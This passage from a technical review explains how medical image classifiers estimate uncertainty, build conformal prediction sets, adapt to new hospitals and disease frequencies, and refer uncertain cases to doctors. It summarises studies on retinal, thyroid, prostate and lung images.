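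A set containing "melanoma or mole" counts as a success if the lesion is a melanoma, even if the clinic then schedules a routine check in a year. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, use the probabilities of an already trained classifier to choose the sets and the resulting actions together, with a penalty for harmful actions. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, the rate of severe action errors was 0.54%, compared with 4.68% for a method that minimises expected risk without the penalty.

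### Why tuning labels can't also calibrate

If a clinic tunes a vision-language model on a few labelled images and calibrates its prediction sets on the same ones, the sets can miss the true diagnosis more often than the stated rate allows. The tuning images are no longer exchangeable with new ones because the model has already learned their labels. Suppose the clinic has 16 images for each of seven diagnoses, 112 in all. After tuning, the model may give the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.6 on 90% of those images, but of at least 0.2 on 90% of new ones. With a threshold calculated from the tuning images, the sets would include only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.6, and would omit the true diagnosis for many new patients.

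The clinic could tune on 56 images and calibrate on the other 56. The tuned model would probably be less accurate, and the standard deviation of set coverage would be nearly 4 points. Alternatively, the clinic could use all 112 images for calibration and leave the model untuned. This preserves the coverage guarantee but may produce long lists of diagnoses.

*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) uses every label for both purposes by adapting an older method, full conformal prediction. For each new image, the software tries every possible diagnosis in turn. To test melanoma, it adds the image to the labelled set as a melanoma, retunes the model on all 113 images and scores each one. Melanoma stays on the list unless the new image's score is too high compared with the other 112. When the software tries the true diagnosis,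 it treats the new image the same way as the labelled ones, so all 113 scores are exchangeable.

This takes one round of tuning per diagnosis for every patient, which is impractical for a whole network. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues therefore freeze the network and refit only the last layer, with a formula that needs no repeated training steps. If $t_c$ is the list of numbers that the model computes from the text for diagnosis $c$, and $v_i$ is the list for image $i$, the new weights for that diagnosis are

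$$w_c = t_c + \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} v_i$$

The experiments used three medical models and nine collections of tissue images, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, with 4 to 19 classes each. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 points. With 16 images per class, tuning and calibrating on the same images in the ordinary way pushed coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the true diagnosis, below the target. The full conformal version kept average coverage at the target, and its sets were nearly 27% smaller than those from the untuned models.

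The formula also makes the method fast enough to use. For 30,000 skin tissue images in 16 classes, refitting the last layer by ordinary training would take at least 2.8 seconds per image, or about 23 hours. The formula takes 30 milliseconds per image, or about 15 minutes.

Results were less consistent on individual collections than on average. Even ordinary split conformal prediction on the untuned models missed the target on some collections, including one of prostate tissue. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that test images come from different patients, and that few-shot sets usually have equal numbers of each diagnosis, while some diagnoses are more common than others among real patients. A clinic where most lesions are moles has the same problem if it calibrates on 16 images of each diagnosis. Its labelled set should match how often each diagnosis occurs among its patients, which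 leaves very few images of rare diseases.

### Adapting without the labels

Another approach avoids the conflict by tuning the model without using the diagnosis of any particular image. In *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) adjust the last layer on the calibration and test images together. The adjustment favors confident predictions on each image while keeping the overall mix of predicted diagnoses close to that of the calibration labels. They then apply ordinary split conformal prediction.

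Across the same nine collections, with a 90% coverage target, the adjustment reduced the average set from 4.00 diagnoses to 3.30, while set coverage went from 89.4% to 89.8%. Accuracy rose from 50.1% to 55.2%, and the adjustment took about one second. Smaller sets alone are not a sign of success. TransCLIP, an existing method that also adapts to test images, cut the average set to 2.16 diagnoses, but set coverage fell to 72.6%.

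This version has a small theoretical gap because it takes the mix of diagnoses from the calibration cases alone, so it doesn't treat the calibration and new images exactly alike. The measured set coverage suggests that the effect was negligible. In practice, the method is limited more by its dependence on the untuned model's predictions, so it can't correct a model that starts out badly wrong. It improves accuracy less than tuning with labels does and needs a batch of new images, though small batches still gave an improvement. *LATA* (2026) also adapts medical vision-language models without labels and needs only their outputs.

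Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, make full conformal prediction practical for tasks with many classes. They first use the untuned model and all the calibration labels to discard very unlikely classes, with an allowed miss rate of 0.5%. They then apply full conformal prediction to the remaining classes, with an allowed miss rate of 9.5%. The combined miss rate is at most 10%, even if the two stages miss different images. They also replace repeated training with a faster way to update the last layer. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this update reduced the time per image from an estimated 500 seconds to 0.33 seconds, and discarding unlikely classes reduced it further to about 30 milliseconds.

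They compared this with splitting the labels in half on 11 collections of general images, none of them medical. With an average of 16 images per class and a 90% target, coverage reached at least 89.5% in 82% of runs, compared with 77% of runs when the labels were split. The median set was smaller (1.9 classes against 2.1), but the mean was larger (2.3 against 2.2) because uncertain images got larger sets. With only four images per class, average coverage fell slightly below the target.

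The formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover the fast version, because its update only approximates a complete refit. However, exact versions gave nearly identical results. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu suggest skipping the first stage when there are only tens or a few hundred classes. A skin clinic with seven diagnoses can test all seven for every patient and keep the whole 10% allowance for the full conformal stage.

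## Checking the system at a new hospital

A frozen policy can work at the hospital that developed it but fail at another, because its calibration, threshold and error bound are all based on the first hospital's patients. The new hospital can correct for some differences with a formula, but most require new labels, and sometimes the classifier is no use there.

### Four kinds of change

Separating the image $x$ from the diagnosis $y$ helps distinguish the ways a new hospital can differ. New equipment changes $p(x \mid y)$, how each disease looks in the images. Different disease frequencies change $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$. A new labelling practice changes $p(y \mid x)$, because experts give the same image a different label. A disease absent from training adds a value of $y$ that the classifier can't output.

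| Change | Probabilities | Flags | Bound on errors among accepted cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New scanner or camera | Wrong by an unknown amount | May multiply, or may miss confident errors | No longer valid |
| New disease frequency | Wrong by a factor the hospital can calculate | Their number changes with the mix of patients | No longer valid |
| New labelling practice | Don't match the new labels | Stay the same, because the images do | No longer valid |
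| Disease absent from training | Zero for the true diagnosis | Appear only if the image happens to confuse the network | No longer valid |

A bound on the share of diseased patients whom the system misses still holds when disease frequency changes, because that share depends only on how diseased patients' images look.

Hospitals may label the same disease by different criteria. One eye hospital may diagnose glaucoma from a photograph, while another also requires a test of the patient's field of vision. The same classifier would then have a different error rate on the same photographs depending on which hospital labelled them. Labels can also conflict within one collection. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, checked 5,318 retinal photographs from two hospitals in Bangladesh and found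 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis. In 167 of these groups, the same photograph was labelled both "glaucoma" and "healthy".

If a patient's disease is not on the classifier's list, any accepted diagnosis for that patient is wrong. Suppose 2% of the new hospital's patients have such a disease, and the policy accepts them as often as anyone else. The error rate among accepted patients then rises from 3% to 4.9%.

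Moving to a new hospital usually changes several things at once. For example, a screening programme has fewer diseased patients than a specialist clinic, and their disease is milder and looks different in the images.

### Correcting for a new disease frequency

Suppose the clinic in the running example, where 20% of 1,000 patients have the disease, gives its system to a hospital where only 5% do. A thousand patients there include 50 with the disease and 950 without, instead of 200 and 800. If 100 of the original patients had a calibrated probability of 0.8, then 80 of them had the disease and 20 did not. At the new hospital, the number of diseased patients with that score falls to a quarter, from 80 to 20, and the number of healthy ones is multiplied by 950/800, from 20 to 23.75. The correct probability is therefore 20 out of 43.75, or about 46%.

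Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any probability $p$. With an old disease frequency $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$,

$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}$$

| Probability at 20% frequency | Corrected for 5% frequency |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |

The correction also changes which patients are flagged. A patient with a probability of 0.8 had a softmax uncertainty score of 0.2 before the correction and has a score of 0.46 after it, close to the maximum of 0.5. A patient with a probability of 0.5 goes from the maximum score to 0.17. The old threshold and its certificate don't apply to the new scores.

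If the hospital doesn't correct the system, the error rate among accepted patients still changes. Suppose the threshold that accepted 150 of 200 patients with three errors accepted 30 who had the disease. At a new hospital where the disease rate is 5% instead of 20%, it would still accept about 150 of 200. The expected error rate would fall from 2% to 0.5% if all three errors were missed disease, but rise to 2.4% if all three were false alarms. An increase in the disease rate from 5% to 20% is more dangerous because it roughly quadruples the share of accepted patients with missed disease.

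*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) describes a workflow for moving a classifier to a hospital where diseases occur at different rates. The new hospital estimates its disease rates from medical records, epidemiological research or its own data, then recalibrates the classifier and resets the decision rule. It must still validate the result on its own images, because the method assumes that each disease looks the same at both hospitals.

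A hospital can also estimate the new frequency from unlabelled images. The usual algorithm starts with a guess, corrects every probability for that frequency, uses the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that this estimate is not guaranteed to approach the true frequency if the classifier is miscalibrated. A new camera can easily cause miscalibration. If its images raise the probabilities of glaucoma that the network gives to healthy eyes, the estimated frequency of glaucoma will rise too. When Sourav and colleagues applied corrections of this type to photographs from other collections, one network's accuracy rose by 8.5 points on one collection, but their ensembles generally became less accurate.

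### A thyroid system that referred most images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) was an early study of uncertainty estimates under dataset shift, using everyday images, text and advertising data. Calibration tended to get worse as the data differed more from the training set, and deep ensembles held up better than the other methods. Two medical studies from 2026 went further by freezing a complete referral policy and applying it to images from elsewhere.

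*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* used 5,000 ultrasound images, 71% of them malignant, to develop an ensemble of five networks. In each round of cross-validation, the researchers trained on 3,000 images, used 400 to decide when to stop training, calibrated on 200, chose thresholds on 400 and tested on 1,000. The policy first sent an image to a radiologist if the five networks disagreed too much, as measured by mutual information. For the remaining images, it suggested no biopsy if the predicted probability of cancer was very low, recommended a biopsy if it was high, and sent everything in between to the radiologist.

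The researchers then applied a frozen version of the classifier to 614 images from another collection, 38% of them malignant. ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and the AUROC for telling malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

With a disagreement limit that should let 80% of images through to the second step at both sites, referrals rose from 31% to 63% of images. The headline increase, from 31% to 84%, also reflects a change in policy, because the 84% comes from a stricter limit that should let through only 50%.

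| | Original images, 80% policy | New images, 80% policy | New images, 50% policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Cleared without biopsy | 443 | 6 | 6 |
| Cancers among those cleared | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy recommended | 3,000 | 221 | 94 |
| Benign among those | 148 | 83 | 22 |
| Wrong suggestions among images not referred | 4.7% | 36.6% | 22.0% |

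The frozen system cleared none of the 236 cancers in the new collection, under either of these policies or any of the three others the researchers tried. If the images are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of cancers cleared is 1.3%. But the system cleared only six images in total, all benign, so the 95% upper bound on the share of cleared images that are malignant is 39%. A policy that clears 1% of images has few chances to miss a cancer and saves radiologists very little reading.

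Under the 80% policy, 38% of the biopsy recommendations on the new images were for benign nodules, compared with 5% on the original images. The lower frequency of cancer in the new images explains some of this increase. The researchers calculated that the share of recommended biopsies that find cancer would fall from 95% to 29% if the cancer frequency fell from 70% to 5% and nothing else changed. At the new images' cancer frequency of 38%, the same calculation gives about 83%. The observed share was 62%, so other differences in the images must account for much of the drop. The study can't show which difference was responsible, because the collections also differed in their source and in how the researchers cropped the nodules.

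Under the 80% policy, the flags also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. With an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the ensemble misclassified 33% of the new images overall, 37% of those it didn't refer and 31% of those it did. It classified nearly all the images it didn't refer as malignant, and 46% of its malignant classifications on the new images were wrong, compared with 16% of its benign ones. The stricter 50% policy did better, with errors on 22% of the images it didn't refer and 35% of those it did.

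### A retinal system that stayed confident

Sourav and colleagues removed the Bangladeshi photographs with conflicting labels, then trained an ensemble of three networks to recognise nine conditions in the rest. They chose a confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy on validation images and applied it unchanged to two public collections, JSIEC and RFMiD.

| | Original hospitals | JSIEC | RFMiD |
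| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 90.9% | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| Photographs accepted | 88% | 67% | 59% |
| Accuracy on accepted photographs | 94.7% | 85.0% | 66.5% |

The system referred more photographs from the new collections, but still far too few. Referral caught about half of the errors in all three cases. That was enough at the original hospitals, where the ensemble made few errors, but on RFMiD one in three accepted diagnoses was still wrong.

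In the outside figures, naming a disease that the collection doesn't label appears to count as an error. A hospital would do better if it knew which of the nine conditions its patients could have. Ruling out the other conditions raised the ensemble's accuracy on all RFMiD photographs to 68.4%, still far below the original 90.9%.

Many of the errors were on healthy eyes. When the ensemble classified eyes as glaucomatous, myopic or healthy, it labelled 56% of the healthy eyes in RFMiD as glaucomatous. On 800 labelled photographs from REFUGE, a larger collection for glaucoma research, it classified only 24% of healthy eyes correctly, compared with 94% at the original hospitals.

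### Why one failure looked safer

Both systems tended to predict disease on unfamiliar images, so their failures were more alike than the headline numbers suggest. The retinal ensemble found 97.5% of the glaucoma in REFUGE and would have looked safe in a study that counted only missed glaucoma. If a study counted all errors, the thyroid system would have looked unsafe, because it made wrong suggestions on 22% to 37% of the images it didn't refer.

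Part of the difference is still real, because the thyroid policy clears a patient only when five networks agree and the predicted probability of cancer is very low. The retinal policy applies one confidence threshold to all nine conditions, so a confident "healthy" passes as easily as a confident "glaucoma". If a shift raises the predicted probability of disease, a strict rule for clearing patients stops clearing them, but a shift won't necessarily raise it.

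*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports a case where missed disease was the main problem. When the system referred 73 of 366 photographs from the collection used for training, it missed no disease among those it accepted. On another collection, it accepted about 80% of photographs and passed 519 diseased eyes as healthy. Recalibration would not have fixed this, because the uncertainty score ranked the errors badly.

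Disagreement between networks can also fail to show which images a system should refer. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compared ensembles on tissue slides from clinics and scanners that were not in the training data. With one of the methods, accuracy on the accepted slides fell as the system referred more slides. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system will refer the images it would get wrong until the hospital has tested it on labelled images from its own patients.

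### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Softmax confidence doesn't measure familiarity, so some developers add a score that does. Before the last layer, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. The developer averages the features of correctly classified images of each diagnosis to get a typical point, or centroid. For a new image with $d$ features $h$ and predicted diagnosis $\hat{y}$, a simple distance score is

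$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h - c_{\hat{y}} \rVert^2}$$

where $c_{\hat{y}}$ is the centroid of the predicted diagnosis and the developer has first put all features on the same scale. With two features and a melanoma centroid at (1, 1), a lesion at (1.3, 0.6) has a distance of 0.35. A photograph of a shoe might land at (6, −4), with a distance of 5, even if softmax gives it a 0.99 probability of melanoma. Mahalanobis distance also allows for features that vary together, and nearest-neighbour distance compares the image with individual training images instead of a centroid.

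*ShiftGuard* tested whether the simple version improves on confidence. It used a network that was 93% accurate on everyday photographs in ten classes and combined the scores with a logistic regression fitted on 1,000 separate images. The last two columns show how many photographs the system could accept with a certified error rate below 5%.

| Score | AUROC for detecting errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted of 10,000 | Accepted, 250 calibration labels | Accepted, 1,000 calibration labels |
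| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 71% | 85% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 71% | 85% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | None | 62% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | None | 81% |

Adding distance made the combined score worse, even though wrong answers tended to lie further from their centroid than right ones (an average of 0.71 compared with 0.56). Most of the decline was among the most confident predictions, where a clinic can least tolerate errors. With 250 labels, no threshold could be certified for the combined score that included distance.

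These results come from one training run, and every test photograph came from the same collection as the training photographs. The results are evidence against using distance to find ordinary mistakes, but they don't show whether distance finds images from a new scanner or of a new disease, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

A hospital that wants this protection could use distance as a separate alarm, and refer any image that lies further out than 99% of the images from the original site. At the original site, this would refer about 1% more of the images, and it wouldn't change the confidence ranking. The alarm will catch an unrelated image, such as a photo of a shoe, and probably a badly exposed scan. It may not catch a new disease, because the network learned features that separate the diseases in its training data, and two diseases that differ in other ways can have similar features.

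### When the true diagnosis isn't on the list

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles encountering a new disease. They gave 12 vision-language models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". A model with useful uncertainty estimates should either choose that option or have lower confidence in its answer.

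Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. Uncertainty hardly changed with any of the eight methods tested, and in some cases it went down. Adding the "none" option while keeping the correct answer lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, so the extra option can explain only a small part of the fall.

The models' uncertainty before the change gave some indication of which correct answers would turn wrong. When the correct option was removed, the most accurate model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.65 for separating these answers from those that would hold up. Fazla and colleagues acknowledge that this is too weak to protect individual patients.

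The experiment isn't a direct test of image classifiers. The models it tested answered only 34% to 47% of the original questions correctly, and they may handle the phrase "none of the options" badly for reasons unrelated to images. But an ordinary classifier is worse off in one way, because it has no "none" option. A clinic should therefore not expect a confidence flag to find diseases outside the classifier's list. It can check its records to learn which unlisted diseases its patients have, and send patients suspected of having one directly to a doctor.

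### Silent running and a local sample

The new hospital can begin by running the system silently for a few weeks, processing every image without showing anyone the output. This needs no labels and puts no patient at risk. The hospital compares the referral rate, the uncertainty scores and the distances with those from the original site. Large shifts show up quickly. Under the thyroid system's 50% policy, about 25 of every 50 images should have passed the disagreement limit, give or take 3 or 4, but only about 10 did on the new collection. Silent running also exposes technical faults, such as software that crops or rotates the images differently.

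Next, the hospital needs to label a random sample of patients, using its own standard for the diagnosis. The sample has to include patients whom the system would accept. Doctors will read the flagged images anyway, but those images can't be used to measure errors among accepted patients.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) divides such a sample into three parts, with each patient in only one. The first part corrects the probabilities, the second sets the thresholds and the third measures the result. The correction adds one number $b$ to every patient's log-odds:

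$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The hospital chooses $b$ so that the average corrected probability equals the share of patients in the first part who have the disease. For a calibrated model that moves from a disease frequency of 20% to one of 5%, $b$ should be near $\ln(4/19)$, or −1.56, which matches the Bayes correction.

With few labels, the estimate of how common the disease is at the new hospital is very uncertain. If 5 of 100 patients have the disease, the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. A patient with an original probability of 80% could then have a correct probability anywhere from 21% to 67%. Records of several thousand past patients would give a much better estimate of the frequency, and the hospital could then use its labels to set the threshold.

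Recalibration can only help if the model still separates diseased from healthy patients, because it doesn't repair ranking. Sourav and colleagues tested a second version of their ensemble, with an extra network for the optic disc. They set a threshold at which the ensemble should correctly classify 90% of normal eyes at the original hospitals, but it correctly classified only 26% of normal eyes in REFUGE. It still ranked REFUGE eyes well, with an AUROC of 0.885, so a threshold set on REFUGE's own labels would have correctly classified 90% of normal eyes and detected 70% of those with glaucoma. On another collection, G1020, the AUROC was 0.51, so no threshold could have made the system useful.

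If the ranking is good enough, the hospital certifies a new threshold the same way the first clinic did. Choosing a threshold that looks right on a few hundred labels is not enough, because such thresholds can vary widely. The thyroid study chose its thresholds on 400 images in each round of cross-validation. Across rounds, the probability of cancer below which the policy cleared a patient ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the referral rate on the test images ranged from 23% to 39%.

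If 5% of patients have the disease, a sample of 200 labelled patients will include only about ten who have it, so even a system that misses none of those ten could be missing up to 26% of all cases. The hospital may therefore use the system for only one kind of decision, such as moving likely cancers up the reading list, until it has more labels. If the hospital can't certify any threshold, doctors should keep reading every image.

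### Monitoring and when to stop

Once the system is in use, the hospital can track the referral rate without labels. With 1,000 images a week and an expected rate of 25%, weekly referrals should fall outside the range of about 209 to 291 by chance only once in several hundred weeks. This check would have caught both of the 2026 failures, since referrals rose from 31% to 63% in the thyroid study and from 12% to 41% on RFMiD.

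The hospital should also check each scanner separately. If one of five scanners goes from 25% referrals to 40%, the overall rate rises only to 28%, which is within the normal range. But that scanner's referrals would rise from 50 to 80 out of its 200 images a week, which is far outside its own normal range. The full distribution of scores is also worth tracking, because the referral rate can stay at 25% while predictions on the accepted images become much more or less certain.

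Monitoring without labels cannot measure the error rate. Suppose the system accepts 100 patients a week at a confidence of about 0.97, and 3 of the diagnoses are wrong. A year later, patients with a new disease start to arrive, and the network classifies it as a harmless one. Now 10 of the 100 diagnoses are wrong, although the confidence and the referral rate have not changed. Such monitoring also misses a change in labelling practice, because neither the images nor the scores change.

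The hospital therefore needs a steady supply of new labels. It could have a doctor read 20 randomly chosen accepted cases each month without seeing the system's answer, which gives 60 cases a quarter. It could then stop using the system if at least 4 of the system's 60 answers are wrong.

| True error rate among accepted cases | Chance that the rule stops the system in one quarter |
| --- | --- |
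| 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 86% |

This rule rarely stops a good system and usually stops a very bad one, but it could easily take several quarters to detect an error rate of 5%. A hospital that needs to react faster has to audit more cases. If the main danger is missed disease, the hospital should choose most of the audited cases from patients the system classified as healthy.

Before the system starts, when nobody yet depends on it, the hospital should write down the other reasons for stopping it. Reasonable ones are a referral rate outside its limits for two weeks in a row, a new scanner, an update to the imaging software, a change in how the hospital defines the disease, and any serious missed diagnosis in a case the system had accepted. If any of these occurs, doctors go back to reading every image, the system goes back to running silently, and the hospital collects a new labelled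 sample before it lets the system accept any more cases.

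## What clinical studies show about flags catching errors

A flag is useful only if it catches more of a classifier's errors than flagging the same number of patients at random would. Most studies on stored images show that flags meet this standard, but the margin varies widely. Many papers report only the classifier's accuracy on unflagged cases, so readers often have to calculate the margin themselves.

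### Counting flagged and unflagged errors

Suppose the clinic in the running example applies its frozen policy to its 200 test patients. The classifier is wrong about 20 of them, and the policy flags 50.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 147 | 150 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The flags catch 17 of the 20 errors, or 85%, by sending 25% of the patients to a doctor. Picking 50 patients at random would catch about 5 errors. The 85% means little without this comparison, because flagging 180 patients at random would catch about 18 errors.

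When a paper gives only error rates, a reader can still recover the share of errors caught. If the classifier is wrong on a share $E$ of all cases and a share $R$ of accepted cases, and its acceptance rate is $A$, then

$$\text{share of errors caught} = 1 - \frac{A\,R}{E}$$

For the clinic, the share of errors caught is $1 - 0.75 \times 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.85$. If patients are referred at random, the share of errors caught equals the share of patients referred on average ($R = E$).

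The 85% figure is trustworthy only if the clinic fixed the threshold before it saw the test labels. Some researchers instead sort the test cases by uncertainty and refer the most uncertain 20%. This is a milder problem because it uses no labels, but a hospital has to set its threshold before patients arrive, and a threshold that referred 20% of the test cases might refer 10% or 40% of the hospital's patients.

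Researchers also sometimes report the combined accuracy of the classifier and the doctor, assuming that the doctor gets every referred case right. Under that assumption, referring 50 random patients would cut the clinic's errors from 20 to 15, so a drop of that size is not evidence that the flags identify likely errors.

Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of the share that flags catch. The 95% interval for 17 out of 20 runs from 62% to 97%. Narrowing it to about 10 points either way would take around 50 errors, or about 500 labelled patients if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time.

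### Early results on retinal photographs

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tested referral using networks trained to detect diabetic retinopathy. They trained the networks on about 28,000 photographs from a public competition and tested them on 53,576 others. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation across Monte Carlo dropout runs.

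In detecting mild or worse disease, the network was right about 87% of the time. Without the most uncertain 20% of photographs, its accuracy was at least 90%. By the formula above, that 20% contained roughly 38% of the errors, about twice what random referral would have caught. Leibig and colleagues plotted accuracy on the test photographs for every possible referral rate and had not fixed the 20% rate in advance.

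On 1,200 photographs from a separate collection, referring 20% also raised the AUROC for detecting diseased eyes from 0.936 to 0.956. Photographs of patients whose diagnosis was unclear tended to be flagged more often. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the flagged photographs came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the accepted ones.

For mild disease, referral based on ordinary softmax output did worse than random at referral rates up to about 30%. Leibig and colleagues concluded that good referral needs a Bayesian method such as Monte Carlo dropout, but Bernhardt and colleagues later found that no score consistently beat softmax at detecting errors. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because Leibig and colleagues compared scores by how well the network separated diseased from healthy eyes among the accepted photographs, not by how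 many errors each score caught.

Diabetic retinopathy became a standard test for uncertainty methods. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) includes a test in which networks trained on photographs showing at most moderate disease are given photographs showing only severe disease. Performance on the accepted photographs still rose steadily as the networks referred more cases.

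### Prostate biopsies with one error left

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, trained a system to find cancer in prostate biopsies. They used 6,951 biopsies for training, 837 for calibration and 794 for testing, and kept each man's biopsies within one of these groups. The system accepted a diagnosis only when the prediction set contained no others. Mehrtens and colleagues object to using prediction sets this way.

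Without flags, the system made 14 errors on 794 biopsies. With a target of 99.9% set coverage, it flagged 175 biopsies (22%), including 13 of the 14 it got wrong. The remaining error was a missed cancer. Referring 175 biopsies at random would have caught about 3 of the errors. The 95% interval for the share of errors caught starts at 66%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the biopsies came from only 123 men.

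The result doesn't establish the 99.9% rate. Olsson and colleagues calibrated each class separately, using 366 biopsies with cancer and 471 without. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 calibration cases in each class, and with fewer the standard method would put both labels in every prediction set. Their version appears to have ruled out a label when the new biopsy fitted that label worse than every calibration biopsy that had it. About 1 in 367 cancers would lose the correct label this way by chance, so these data support a miss rate of about 0.3% instead of 0.1%, and the one missed cancer among 354 is consistent with that.

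Olsson and colleagues also tested the system on 179 biopsies of atypical tissue, such as rare cancers and harmless changes that look like cancer. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 80% of the biopsies, and random referral at that rate would have caught about 35 of the 44 errors. The system cleared none of the benign biopsies in this group. It called two of them cancer and flagged the rest.

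Flags helped less when the task was to grade the cancers from 1 to 5. The system alone gave the wrong grade to 117 of 354 cancers. With a target of 80%, 62 prediction sets missed the right grade, and another 160 were empty or contained several grades including the right one. Referring 160 cancers to a pathologist at random would have left about 64 wrong grades. The flags may have done slightly better than this suggests, because some of the 62 sets probably also contained several grades and would have been referred. Pathologists often disagree about grades, and a set of two neighbouring grades may still be useful to them.

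The error guarantee failed on images from other scanners and laboratories, although 10 to 49 biopsies were enough to detect the change. Olsson and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test the method prospectively, on new patients as they arrive.

### Lung cancer slides and thresholds from training data

Researchers in several earlier pathology studies picked the uncertainty threshold by hand after seeing the scores on the validation data. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* and set their thresholds using only training slides.

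Their networks distinguished two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The software cut each slide into small tiles and ran each one through the network 30 times with dropout on. It discarded tiles whose uncertainty exceeded a first threshold, then compared the average uncertainty of the remaining tiles with a second threshold for the whole slide. They chose each threshold by cross-validation within the training slides, using the value that maximized the share of wrong predictions above it minus the share of right predictions above it.

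The training data were 941 slides from a public cancer collection. On patients from a second collection, a standard network was right 85.3% of the time, while the network with flags was right for about 97.5% of the patients it was confident about. The network with flags therefore gave confident wrong answers for at most about 2.5 in 100 patients, however many it was confident about, compared with 14.7 wrong answers in 100 from the standard network. On 190 slides from the Mayo Clinic, the standard network was right 94.1% of the time, and all the confident predictions were right.

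These comparisons involve separately trained networks, so the flags may not account for the whole improvement. This also applies to a test on 2,456 adenocarcinomas from organs other than the lung. The standard network misclassified about 580 of them. The network with flags accepted 59% and misclassified about 70 of those. Random referral at the same rate would have left about 345 errors.

Flags offered less protection when neither of the network's two possible diagnoses was right. Dolezal and colleagues ran the network on 4,015 slides of tumours that belonged to neither type. It flagged 78.5% of them and gave the other 862 wrong labels with high confidence. A laboratory that might receive such slides would need another check before accepting the network's answer.

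In *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion*, other researchers applied the method to head CT scans to predict whether a brain haemorrhage will grow. They ran the model on each scan 100 times with dropout.

### Deferring only where the doctor does better

An uncertainty flag sends a case to a doctor even if doctors do no better than the classifier on cases like it. Learned deferral is meant to avoid this by comparing how doctors and the classifier did on past cases.

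Suppose a hospital has old images with the classifier's score, the doctors' decision and the true diagnosis. Among 100 images with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the classifier was right 70 times and the doctors 85 times, so referring such images to doctors should prevent about 15 errors per 100. Among 100 images with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, the classifier was right 72 times and the doctors 71 times. An uncertainty flag would refer both groups, but a rule learned from these records would refer only the first, so the doctors wouldn't spend time on the second.

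Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave a learned rule information about the classifier's uncertainty. For fluid around the lung on chest X-rays, the rule deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for a learned rule without that information. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are right.)

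*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes CoDoC, a better-known system developed for breast cancer and tuberculosis screening. CoDoC uses past cases to learn the confidence scores at which an existing AI system is more reliable than the usual clinical reading. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures come from stored mammograms, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

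*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the same idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the network was better at recognising early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

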